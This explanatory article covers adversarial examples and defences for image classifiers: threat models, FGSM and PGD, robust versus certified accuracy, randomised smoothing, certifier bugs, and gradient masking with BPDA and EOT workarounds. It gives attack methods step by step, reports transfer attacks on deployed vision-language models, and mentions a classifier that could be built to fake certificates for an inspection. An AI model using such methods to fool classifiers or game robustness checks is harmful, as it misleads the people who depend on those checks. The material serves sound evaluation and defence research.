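# Defences against adversarial attacks on neural networks, and how far their reported gains can be trusted

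## Adversarial attacks, threat models and robust accuracy

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to an input, usually a small one, that makes the network give a wrong answer. In the standard case, someone alters a photograph's colour values by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and a technique that makes networks harder to fool in this way a defence. Malware detectors, spam filters and speech recognisers have the same problem, but most of the research concerns image classifiers.

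### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes the colour values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A colour image stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. Software usually divides them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An image of 32 × 32 pixels is then a list $x$ of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The network combines these with its parameters $\theta$, the numbers set during training, to produce one score for each class. The predicted label $f(x)$ is the class with the highest score.

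Most of the evidence on defences comes from three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs at the same size, sorted into 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers commonly feed them to networks at 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers per image.

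The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$. This gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. For a CIFAR image it has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value, and a positive entry means that raising that value slightly will raise the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, can also compute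 this one in a single backward pass through the network.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

Spammers were already getting messages past simple classifiers in the early 2000s. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that deep image networks had a similar weakness. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that gave $f(x + r) = l$ while keeping every colour value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate optimiser. For every network and image they tried, the optimiser found a change that was hard to see.

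"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, added to images whose values ran from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to 0%. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size.

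A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation for adversarial examples and a much faster attack. Both depend on a precise limit on how much the attacker may change the input.

### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker may change, what the attacker wants and what the attacker knows about the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker who may change anything can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

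An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label. Papers that propose defences usually test untargeted attacks, because a model that resists all misclassification also resists targeted attacks.

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, limits how much the attacker may change. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes, so that the altered image is $x + \delta$. The most common limit is the L-infinity budget, which caps the largest change to any single value:

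$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. On the original scale of whole numbers this means 8 levels out of 255, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker may move all 3,072 values at once, each in its own direction. The L2 budget caps the overall length of the change:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \epsilon$$

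*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. On a CIFAR image, an attacker with that L2 budget could change one colour value by half its range, or every value by about 2.3 levels. Changing every value by 8 levels produces a change of L2 length 1.74, far over the limit. A model can therefore be robust under one of these budgets and weak under the other, so a robustness claim applies only to the budget it names.

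The budget has to be small enough that the true label stays the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that if the attacker may move each pixel value by more than 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, they can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could do well.

Small budgets of this kind describe real attackers poorly. Someone who wants to get past a filter can rotate the image, crop it or put a sticker on the object, and none of these is a small change to each pixel. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the budgets as a minimum test. They argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, although passing does not show that the model is safe in use.

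A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be the probability of every class or just the winning label, and the number of queries may be capped. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing by default, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks within the same budget, but the reverse does not hold.

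A transfer attack targets a model without access to its gradients. The attacker computes the altered image on a different model, often one trained for the purpose, and then applies it to the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that MNIST images altered to fool one network fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. Mądry and colleagues measured how much weaker a transfer attack can be than a white-box attack, using a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked images). The network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack. When they ran the same attack on an independently trained copy and transferred the images, the accuracy was 64.2%. With images from a copy that had received only ordinary training, it was 86.0%, so a test using only those images would suggest that the attack barely affects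 the network.

Adversarial images also transfer to commercial systems. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) used public image encoders to alter images within a budget of 16/255, and tested them on three deployed models that answer questions about images. GPT-6.1 Sol described the attacker's chosen picture in 36.8% of 1,000 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 72.1% and Gemini 4 Argon in 50.7%.

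### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, and a model with no hidden layers is enough to demonstrate this argument. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

Take a classifier with two classes and one score, $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where the $w_i$ are its weights. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. A change $\delta$ shifts the score by $w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. Under an L-infinity budget no term of this sum can exceed $\epsilon |w_i|$, and every term reaches that limit when $\delta_i = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w_i)$, which means adding $\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative. The largest possible shift is therefore

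$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the shift in the score is 0.0314 × 307.2, or about 9.6. This assumes that every colour value can change by the full $\epsilon$ without going below 0 or above 1. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, a shift of 9.6 is enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 99.2% to 0.8%.

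A change of the same size with random signs moves the score much less. Each colour value still moves by 8 levels, but the terms mostly cancel. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.1, the typical shift is $\epsilon \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.17. The aimed change moves the score 55 times as far. This is why Szegedy's networks tolerated heavy noise but failed on faint adversarial changes. The gap widens with the number of inputs, because the aimed shift grows in proportion to that number and the random shift only with its square root.

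For a linear model the argument is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after a change of this kind with $\epsilon = 0.25$, which leaves MNIST digits legible because they are almost purely black and white. For deep networks the argument is an approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues supported it indirectly, by showing that an attack that treats the network as linear works on it.

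### The one-step attack and PGD

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Close to $x$, a small change $\delta$ alters the loss by roughly $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. This is the linear score again, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the same choice of signs is the best one:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

FGSM needs one gradient and moves every value by the full budget in one go. Its weakness is that the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide 8 levels away. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) therefore split the move into small steps, changing each value by one level at a time and recomputing the gradient after each step. Mądry and colleagues began the same procedure from a random point within the budget, and under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD, it became the standard attack. As Tramèr, Carlini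 and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write it for the L-infinity case, one step is

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t, y))\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj brings the result back within the budget.

It helps to follow a single colour value through one step, counting in levels, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$. Suppose the value was 120 in the original photograph and earlier steps have moved it to 127. The attacker runs the current image through the network and computes the gradient of the loss, and the entry for this value turns out to be +0.0004. Only its sign counts, so the value moves by a full step of +2, exactly as it would if the entry were a thousand times larger. That makes 129. The budget allows 112 to 128, so projection pulls the value back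 to 128. Finally, clipping keeps the value between 0 and 255, which changes nothing here. It would matter for a dark value that started at 3: the budget alone would allow it to fall to −5, and clipping stops it at 0. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) combines both limits in one expression, where $x$ is the original value and $x'$ the value after the step:

$$\min\{255,\; x + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x - \epsilon,\; x'\}\}$$

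Each step updates all 3,072 values this way at once, and the next step uses a new gradient. For an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length 1, and projection shrinks the total change whenever it is longer than $\epsilon$. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

Taking more steps makes the attack stronger. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, with the same perturbation limit in all three tests.

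### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. For $N$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change in the allowed set $\Delta$, puts a worst case inside the sum:

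$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i]$$

The minimum is 1 only if no allowed change causes an error. Making no change is also allowed, so an image that the model gets wrong from the start counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy is calculated by taking the worst case for each image before averaging over images. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly. One attack fools it on images 1, 2 and 3, and another on images 3, 4 and 5. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, so the average of the two is also 70%, but the model has failed on five images and its robust accuracy is at most 50%. Tests on blurred or noisy photographs average over the corruptions as well as the images, because nobody is choosing the corruption to cause an error.

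Some papers report an attack success rate, which often counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Measured this way, it is not the complement of robust accuracy, though it is easy to mistake for it. For the network with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, the success rate is about 48%, but the network misclassifies 54% of all test images under attack.

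Nobody can compute the minimum in the definition by trying every change. If each colour value can change by up to 8 whole levels in either direction, one CIFAR image has up to $17^{3072}$ altered versions, a count with about 3,780 digits. Researchers instead run PGD, or a fixed suite of attacks such as AutoAttack, and report the share of images the model still classifies correctly.

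## What a measured robust accuracy proves

Such a test gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The definition covers every change within the budget, while a twenty-step PGD attack tries only twenty changes per image. As Goodfellow (2018) explains in *New CleverHans Feature*, an attempt that fools the model proves that it is not robust on that image, but if every attempt fails, a change that nobody tried may still fool it. A paper that reports 60% has therefore established that the true value is 60% or less, and further attacks can lower the figure but not raise it.

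Measured robust accuracy can be much higher than the true value. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. The model builds on an existing robust network, and when adversarial images computed on that network were added to the test, its accuracy fell to 64.20%. The model was the same in both tests, so its true robust accuracy was at most 64.20%.

### Combining attacks image by image

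Robust accuracy measures the worst case for each image, so a tester who runs several attacks has to combine their results image by image. Suppose a model correctly classifies nine of ten test images before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4 and attack B on images 3 to 6. The model classifies only three images correctly under both attacks, so its measured robust accuracy is 30%, although either attack alone would give 50%.

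| Images | Unaltered | Attack A | Attack B | A and B combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3–4 | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5–6 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 7–9 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **50%** | **50%** | **30%** |

Reporting the lower accuracy from the two attacks would give 50%, but the model classifies only images 7 to 9 correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy on the ten images is at most 30%.

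The error can be far greater than 20 points. Goodfellow gives the example of $n$ attacks on $n$ images, where each attack fools the model on a different image and no others. With 1,000 images, the model has 99.9% accuracy against each attack, although every image has an attack that fools it. Goodfellow calls combining attacks image by image "attack bundling", and added it to CleverHans, a software library of attacks. Running PGD from many random starting points is also a form of bundling. Bundling saves computation, because the tester can drop an image as soon as one attack succeeds on it. It also makes defences easier to compare. Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers otherwise end up claiming that defence A is better against attack X and defence B against attack Y, which is of little use if one of the attacks is weak.

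Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several altered images before choosing one, which a white-box attacker can do on a private copy of the model. If the model's predictions vary randomly, an image that fooled it once may fail the next time, so the attacker chooses the one that fools it most often over repeated runs.

### Certificates give a lower bound

A certificate for an input is a radius together with a mathematical guarantee that no change smaller than the radius alters the prediction. Certified accuracy at a budget $\epsilon$ is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose certificate reaches $\epsilon$. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because images without such a certificate may still be robust. If images 7 and 8 in the example above had such certificates, robust accuracy would be 20% or 30%, depending on image 9.

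An exact method would determine whether each image has an adversarial example. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers mostly use conservative methods, which may fail to certify an image even when no adversarial example exists.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest of these. It starts with the range that each colour value can take within the budget and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. For a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each range:

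$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\, r_{k-1}$$

A ReLU unit then applies the ReLU function to both ends of its input range. The image has a certificate if, for every other class, the lowest possible value of the correct class's score minus that class's score is above zero.

A small network shows why the method is conservative. Let the input $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let two units compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. Their sum is $|x|$, which never exceeds 1. The method gives each unit a range from 0 to 1, and so gives the sum a range from 0 to 2, because it ignores that the two units cannot be active at once. If the model's lead over the next class is 1.5 minus this sum, the true lead never falls below 0.5, but the computed lower limit is −0.5, so the method cannot certify the input.

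Another approach limits how fast the scores can change. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if changing the input by a length $d$ changes its list of scores by a length of at most $L \times d$. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate for L2 changes:

$$R = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

Computing the certified radius takes a single run of the network if the Lipschitz constant $L$ is known and small. Designers usually keep $L$ at 1 by using layers that never enlarge a change in their input. The lead alone does not show how robust a prediction is. Brau and colleagues followed one CIFAR-10 image in an ordinary network, where a lead of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. In a network with a limited Lipschitz constant, the same image had a certified radius of about 0.24.

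### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) obtained certificates for networks of any size by changing how a network makes its prediction. Their "smoothed" classifier returns the label that the original network gives most often when random noise is added to the image.

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$. Make 100 copies of the image, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, and run the original network on each copy. Call the most frequent label A.
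2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the network answers A.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit $p_A$ on the true probability of A under noise, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return label A and a radius. Otherwise abstain.

If $p_B$ is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up label, the certified L2 radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

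The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.841 becomes 1. In practice Cohen and colleagues set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which shortens the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the network outputs A for 84,500 of the 100,000 copies, the lower limit is about 0.841, $\Phi^{-1}(0.841)$ is 1.00, and the certified radius is 0.50. If the network output A for every copy, the lower limit would be 0.99993 and the radius 1.91. No image can get a larger certificate with this many samples and this noise level, even if the network outputs A for every possible input.

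The proof works by finding the worst network that fits the evidence. When an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the noisy copies spread around $x + \delta$ instead of $x$. The only known fact about the network is that it answers A with probability at least $p_A$ around $x$. Of all networks for which this holds, the one that loses most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and its probability of answering A drops to

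$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers the probability to $\Phi(1 - 0.6)$, or 66%, so A still wins the vote. A change of length 0.5 lowers it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. The argument holds for any network architecture.

The guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier, and the original network may be as easy to fool as before. The original network also has to classify very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with added noise. On ImageNet they certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. They tested 500 images, so the sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, so we would expect up to ten false certificates in a test set of 10,000.

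### The best certified results

The strongest recent L2 results come from smoothing and from Lipschitz networks. *LipNeXt*, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), is a Lipschitz network with up to two billion parameters, and its certificates do not depend on sampling. On ImageNet it raised the best certified accuracy among Lipschitz networks at radius 1 from 14.2% to 22.4%.

| Result | Dataset | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
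|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |

At radius 1 on ImageNet, the new network is still well behind the smoothed classifier of 2019, and smoothing has improved since then. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. It trains the classifier to adapt to the generator's errors, and it set new records for L2 certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

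The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is harder. There *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports a clear lead for Lipschitz-based methods. One older model on RobustBench has both a lower and an upper bound on its robust accuracy. It is a five-layer network from 2020, which its developers trained so that its robustness would be easy to verify. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two, and only 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. But its clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, is just 44.73%. The model at the top of the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, but that robust accuracy is only an upper bound.

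### Should only certificates count?

Cohen and colleagues argue for certificates because researchers have broken many uncertified defences that had looked strong. When an attack fails against an uncertified model, nobody can normally tell whether the prediction is robust or the attack was too weak. A certificate holds against every attack within its budget, including those nobody has invented yet.

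One reply is that the certified radii are small. An L2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, moves each colour value by about 0.65 on the 0–255 scale, and a change of 108/255 moves it by just under 2. An L2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every change allowed by the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. That is about four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius that Hu and colleagues report.

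Certificates also require extra computation or restrict the network's design. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image on one graphics card, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 noisy copies without a certificate. Lipschitz networks can be certified in a single run but need special layers. Standard attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

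The five-layer network would be more robust than the model at the top of the leaderboard only if new attacks lowered the leader's score by more than 41 points. Some defences have lost that much, but the figures for adversarially trained models have been fairly stable. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%. Accepting only certificates would mean treating this network as no better than an undefended one, which seems too strict.

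*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that people misread certificates. A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. If an attacker has already altered an image, the wrong label may itself be certified. A classifier that gives every input the same label would have all its predictions certified. Attackers can even use published radii to work out where not to search. A certificate for small pixel changes also normally does not cover rotations. These are good reasons not to rely on certificates to detect attacks in a deployed product. They matter less for a benchmark, where the testers know the correct labels and start from unaltered images, so certified accuracy is still a valid lower bound on robust accuracy for the stated budget.

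### When certificates are wrong

The proofs behind randomized smoothing assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, exploited this rounding to produce false certificates. Their simplest example is a classifier that takes a single number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and outputs 1 if the result exactly equals the original. When the input is 210/255 plus noise, the way that sum was rounded makes the test always succeed. When the input is 0 plus noise, the test succeeds only 46% of the time. The standard smoothing procedure certified that the majority vote would not change within 1.26 of 210/255, but it changes at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

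Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images. Their classifier, which sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups of classes, got 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They worry that a company could build such a classifier on purpose to pass an inspection. They also proposed a corrected procedure that takes almost no extra computation for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the flawed procedure, so their result does not suggest that published smoothing figures are far off.

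Rounding can also break certificates for models that nobody has tampered with. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched just inside the certified radius for points where rounding had made the radius slightly too large. They succeeded on up to 15% of attempts against an MNIST network when ordinary floating-point software measured the length of the change. The rate was lower, but above zero, when they required the true length to stay within the radius. Many of these violations are so small that they hardly change what the certificate means in practice. Subtracting a fixed safety margin from the radius does not always help, because the size of the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues instead recommend arithmetic that tracks the rounding error at every step.

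A programming mistake can make a reported certified accuracy far too high. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, trained an MNIST network with no defence. They then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially the same. Because of a bug, a published certifier computed far too small a Lipschitz constant for the rescaled network and reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

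A related weakness is that many certifiers estimate the Lipschitz constant with an algorithm that approaches the true value from below. If the algorithm stops early, the estimate is too small, and since the certificate divides by it, the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues point to algorithms that approach from above, which avoid the problem. Tobler and colleagues went further and wrote a certifier whose code they checked with a program verifier.

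It is still worth running attacks on a certified model. Accuracy under attack can never fall below certified accuracy if both are computed correctly, so when it does, the certifier is wrong.

### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness measures how often random changes fool a model, whereas robust accuracy depends on the single worst change. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it as

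$$PR(x, \gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta) = y]\big]$$

where $\delta$ is drawn at random from a chosen distribution of changes within the limit $\gamma$. If one random change in 10,000 fools the model, the image scores 99.99% here and zero in robust accuracy.

Supporters of probabilistic robustness consider it more practical, because many applications only need the risk of an error to stay below some threshold. It is also much easier to estimate, because random sampling gives a confidence interval with upper and lower ends, which attacks cannot provide for robust accuracy. But an attacker does not choose changes at random, and the linear model in the previous section showed that an aimed change can move a score much further than a random one, so probabilistic robustness is a sensible measure for sensor noise but a poor one for a deliberate opponent.

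Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, and it often improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. Those methods kept clean accuracy higher but had lower worst-case robustness, so a good probabilistic score is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker.

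Randomised smoothing also uses random noise, but to prove a worst-case guarantee. The guarantee depends on chance only because there is a 0.1% risk that the estimate from the noise samples is wrong.

### CLEVER and the problem with estimated bounds

Some scores are meant to measure robustness without running an attack. The best known is CLEVER, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues presented in 2018. It estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Like a Lipschitz certificate, it divides the model's lead over another class by the steepest rate at which that lead can change near the image. This maximum is hard to compute for a large network, so CLEVER samples random points around the image, measures the gradient at each, and estimates the largest gradient using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

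Goodfellow objected that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound, and that the estimate fails in the same cases as many attacks. Consider a network that rounds each colour value to a few levels before its first layer. Its output is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are zero and the estimated distance is infinite. An attacker can still fool the network by pushing some of the values across a rounding threshold. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless but inputs that fool it still exist. Weng and colleagues responded with a version that replaces the rounding step with a smooth function when computing gradients. This corrects the estimate if the evaluator has recognised that the step is a problem, but an unnoticed step can still make a weak model look robust.

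## Gradient masking: when attacks fail but the weakness remains

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless without removing its adversarial examples. It distorts the results of attacks as well as the CLEVER score. PGD needs a useful gradient at every step, so it fails against such a model, and a tester who relies on it records a robust accuracy far above the true one. An attacker who searches in another way can still find adversarial examples within the budget.

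Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They tested defensive distillation, a training method that makes the gradients around the training images very small. FGSM, the one-step attack, failed when they ran it directly on a distilled MNIST network. They then trained a substitute network on the labels that the distilled network returned, ran FGSM on the substitute, and fed the resulting images to the distilled network. This attack worked at every setting of the defence they tried.

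### A defence that rounds every pixel

Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it:

$$q(x_i) = 16 \cdot \text{round}(x_i / 16)$$

Every value from 104 to 119 becomes 112, and every value from 120 to 135 becomes 128. A tiny change to a value of 118 leaves the rounded value at 112, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so PGD never moves the image from its starting point. If the attack starts from a random point within the budget, the test measures only how well the model performs on images with random noise.

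The model is no harder to fool than before. In the first section, an attacker with a budget of 8 levels could shift the linear classifier's score by about 9.6. With the rounding step in front of that classifier, the attacker again moves every value by 8 in the direction of its weight's sign. A value of 118 with a positive weight goes to 126, which rounds to 128 instead of 112, so the classifier receives a change of 16. A value of 106 goes to 114 and still rounds to 112, so the classifier receives no change. About half of the values cross a threshold and move by 16, so the average change is still 8 and the score still shifts by about 9.6.

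The altered image that fools the undefended classifier therefore also fools the classifier with rounding, although PGD makes no progress when run on the classifier with rounding. An attacker only has to compute the image without the rounding step.

Engineers round a network's numbers to save memory and computing time, not for security. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), which covers language models on local devices, warns that heavily rounded networks look resistant to gradient attacks because rounding masks their gradients. An attacker can compute the change to the input on a full-precision copy and transfer it. Such attacks often have a higher success rate against the rounded network than against an unrounded one.

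### Three forms of broken gradient

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts gradients as masked if they are zero, are too noisy or point in the wrong direction, whether or not the developer knows about the problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design necessarily causes masking, and distinguished three forms.

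- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. The defence contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or a computation that is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defence makes a random choice such as resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one choice can be a poor guide to the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that run many computations in sequence. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the stages. If each of 100 stages has a derivative of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and if each has a derivative of 1.1, it is about 14,000.

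Training can also produce masking unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) examined networks trained on images altered by a one-step attack. Such a network can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by changing its gradients so that the attack produces harmless images. The experiments pointed to the second outcome, since even undefended networks could easily classify the images that the attack produced on the trained networks.

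### Replacing the broken step: BPDA

Athalye and colleagues proposed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to get around shattered gradients. Backpropagation runs the image forward through the network to get the output, then works backward to get the derivatives. BPDA keeps the real defence in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the step that shatters the gradients with a smooth function that gives similar results.

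Many defences change the image only slightly, so $q(x) \approx x$, and the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. For a classifier $f$ behind the defence $q$, this gives

$$\nabla_x f(q(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = q(x)}$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one. Suppose a colour value starts at 113, the step size is 2 and the gradient at the rounded image is positive. The first three steps move the value to 115, 117 and 119, which all round to 112. The fourth moves it to 121, the most a budget of 8 allows, and this rounds to 128. PGD with the true gradient would leave the value at 113.

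The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The attack must also keep the real defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

### Averaging over randomness: EOT

Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, deals with defences that make random choices. Write $f_r$ for the classifier when the random choice is $r$. The attacker looks for a change that works on average over these choices, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

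$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] \approx \frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x) + \dots + \nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n}$$

At each step the attacker samples $n$ of the random choices the defence could make, computes a gradient for each and changes the image along the average gradient. The attacker needs to know the distribution of these choices, but not which one the defence will make when it classifies the altered image.

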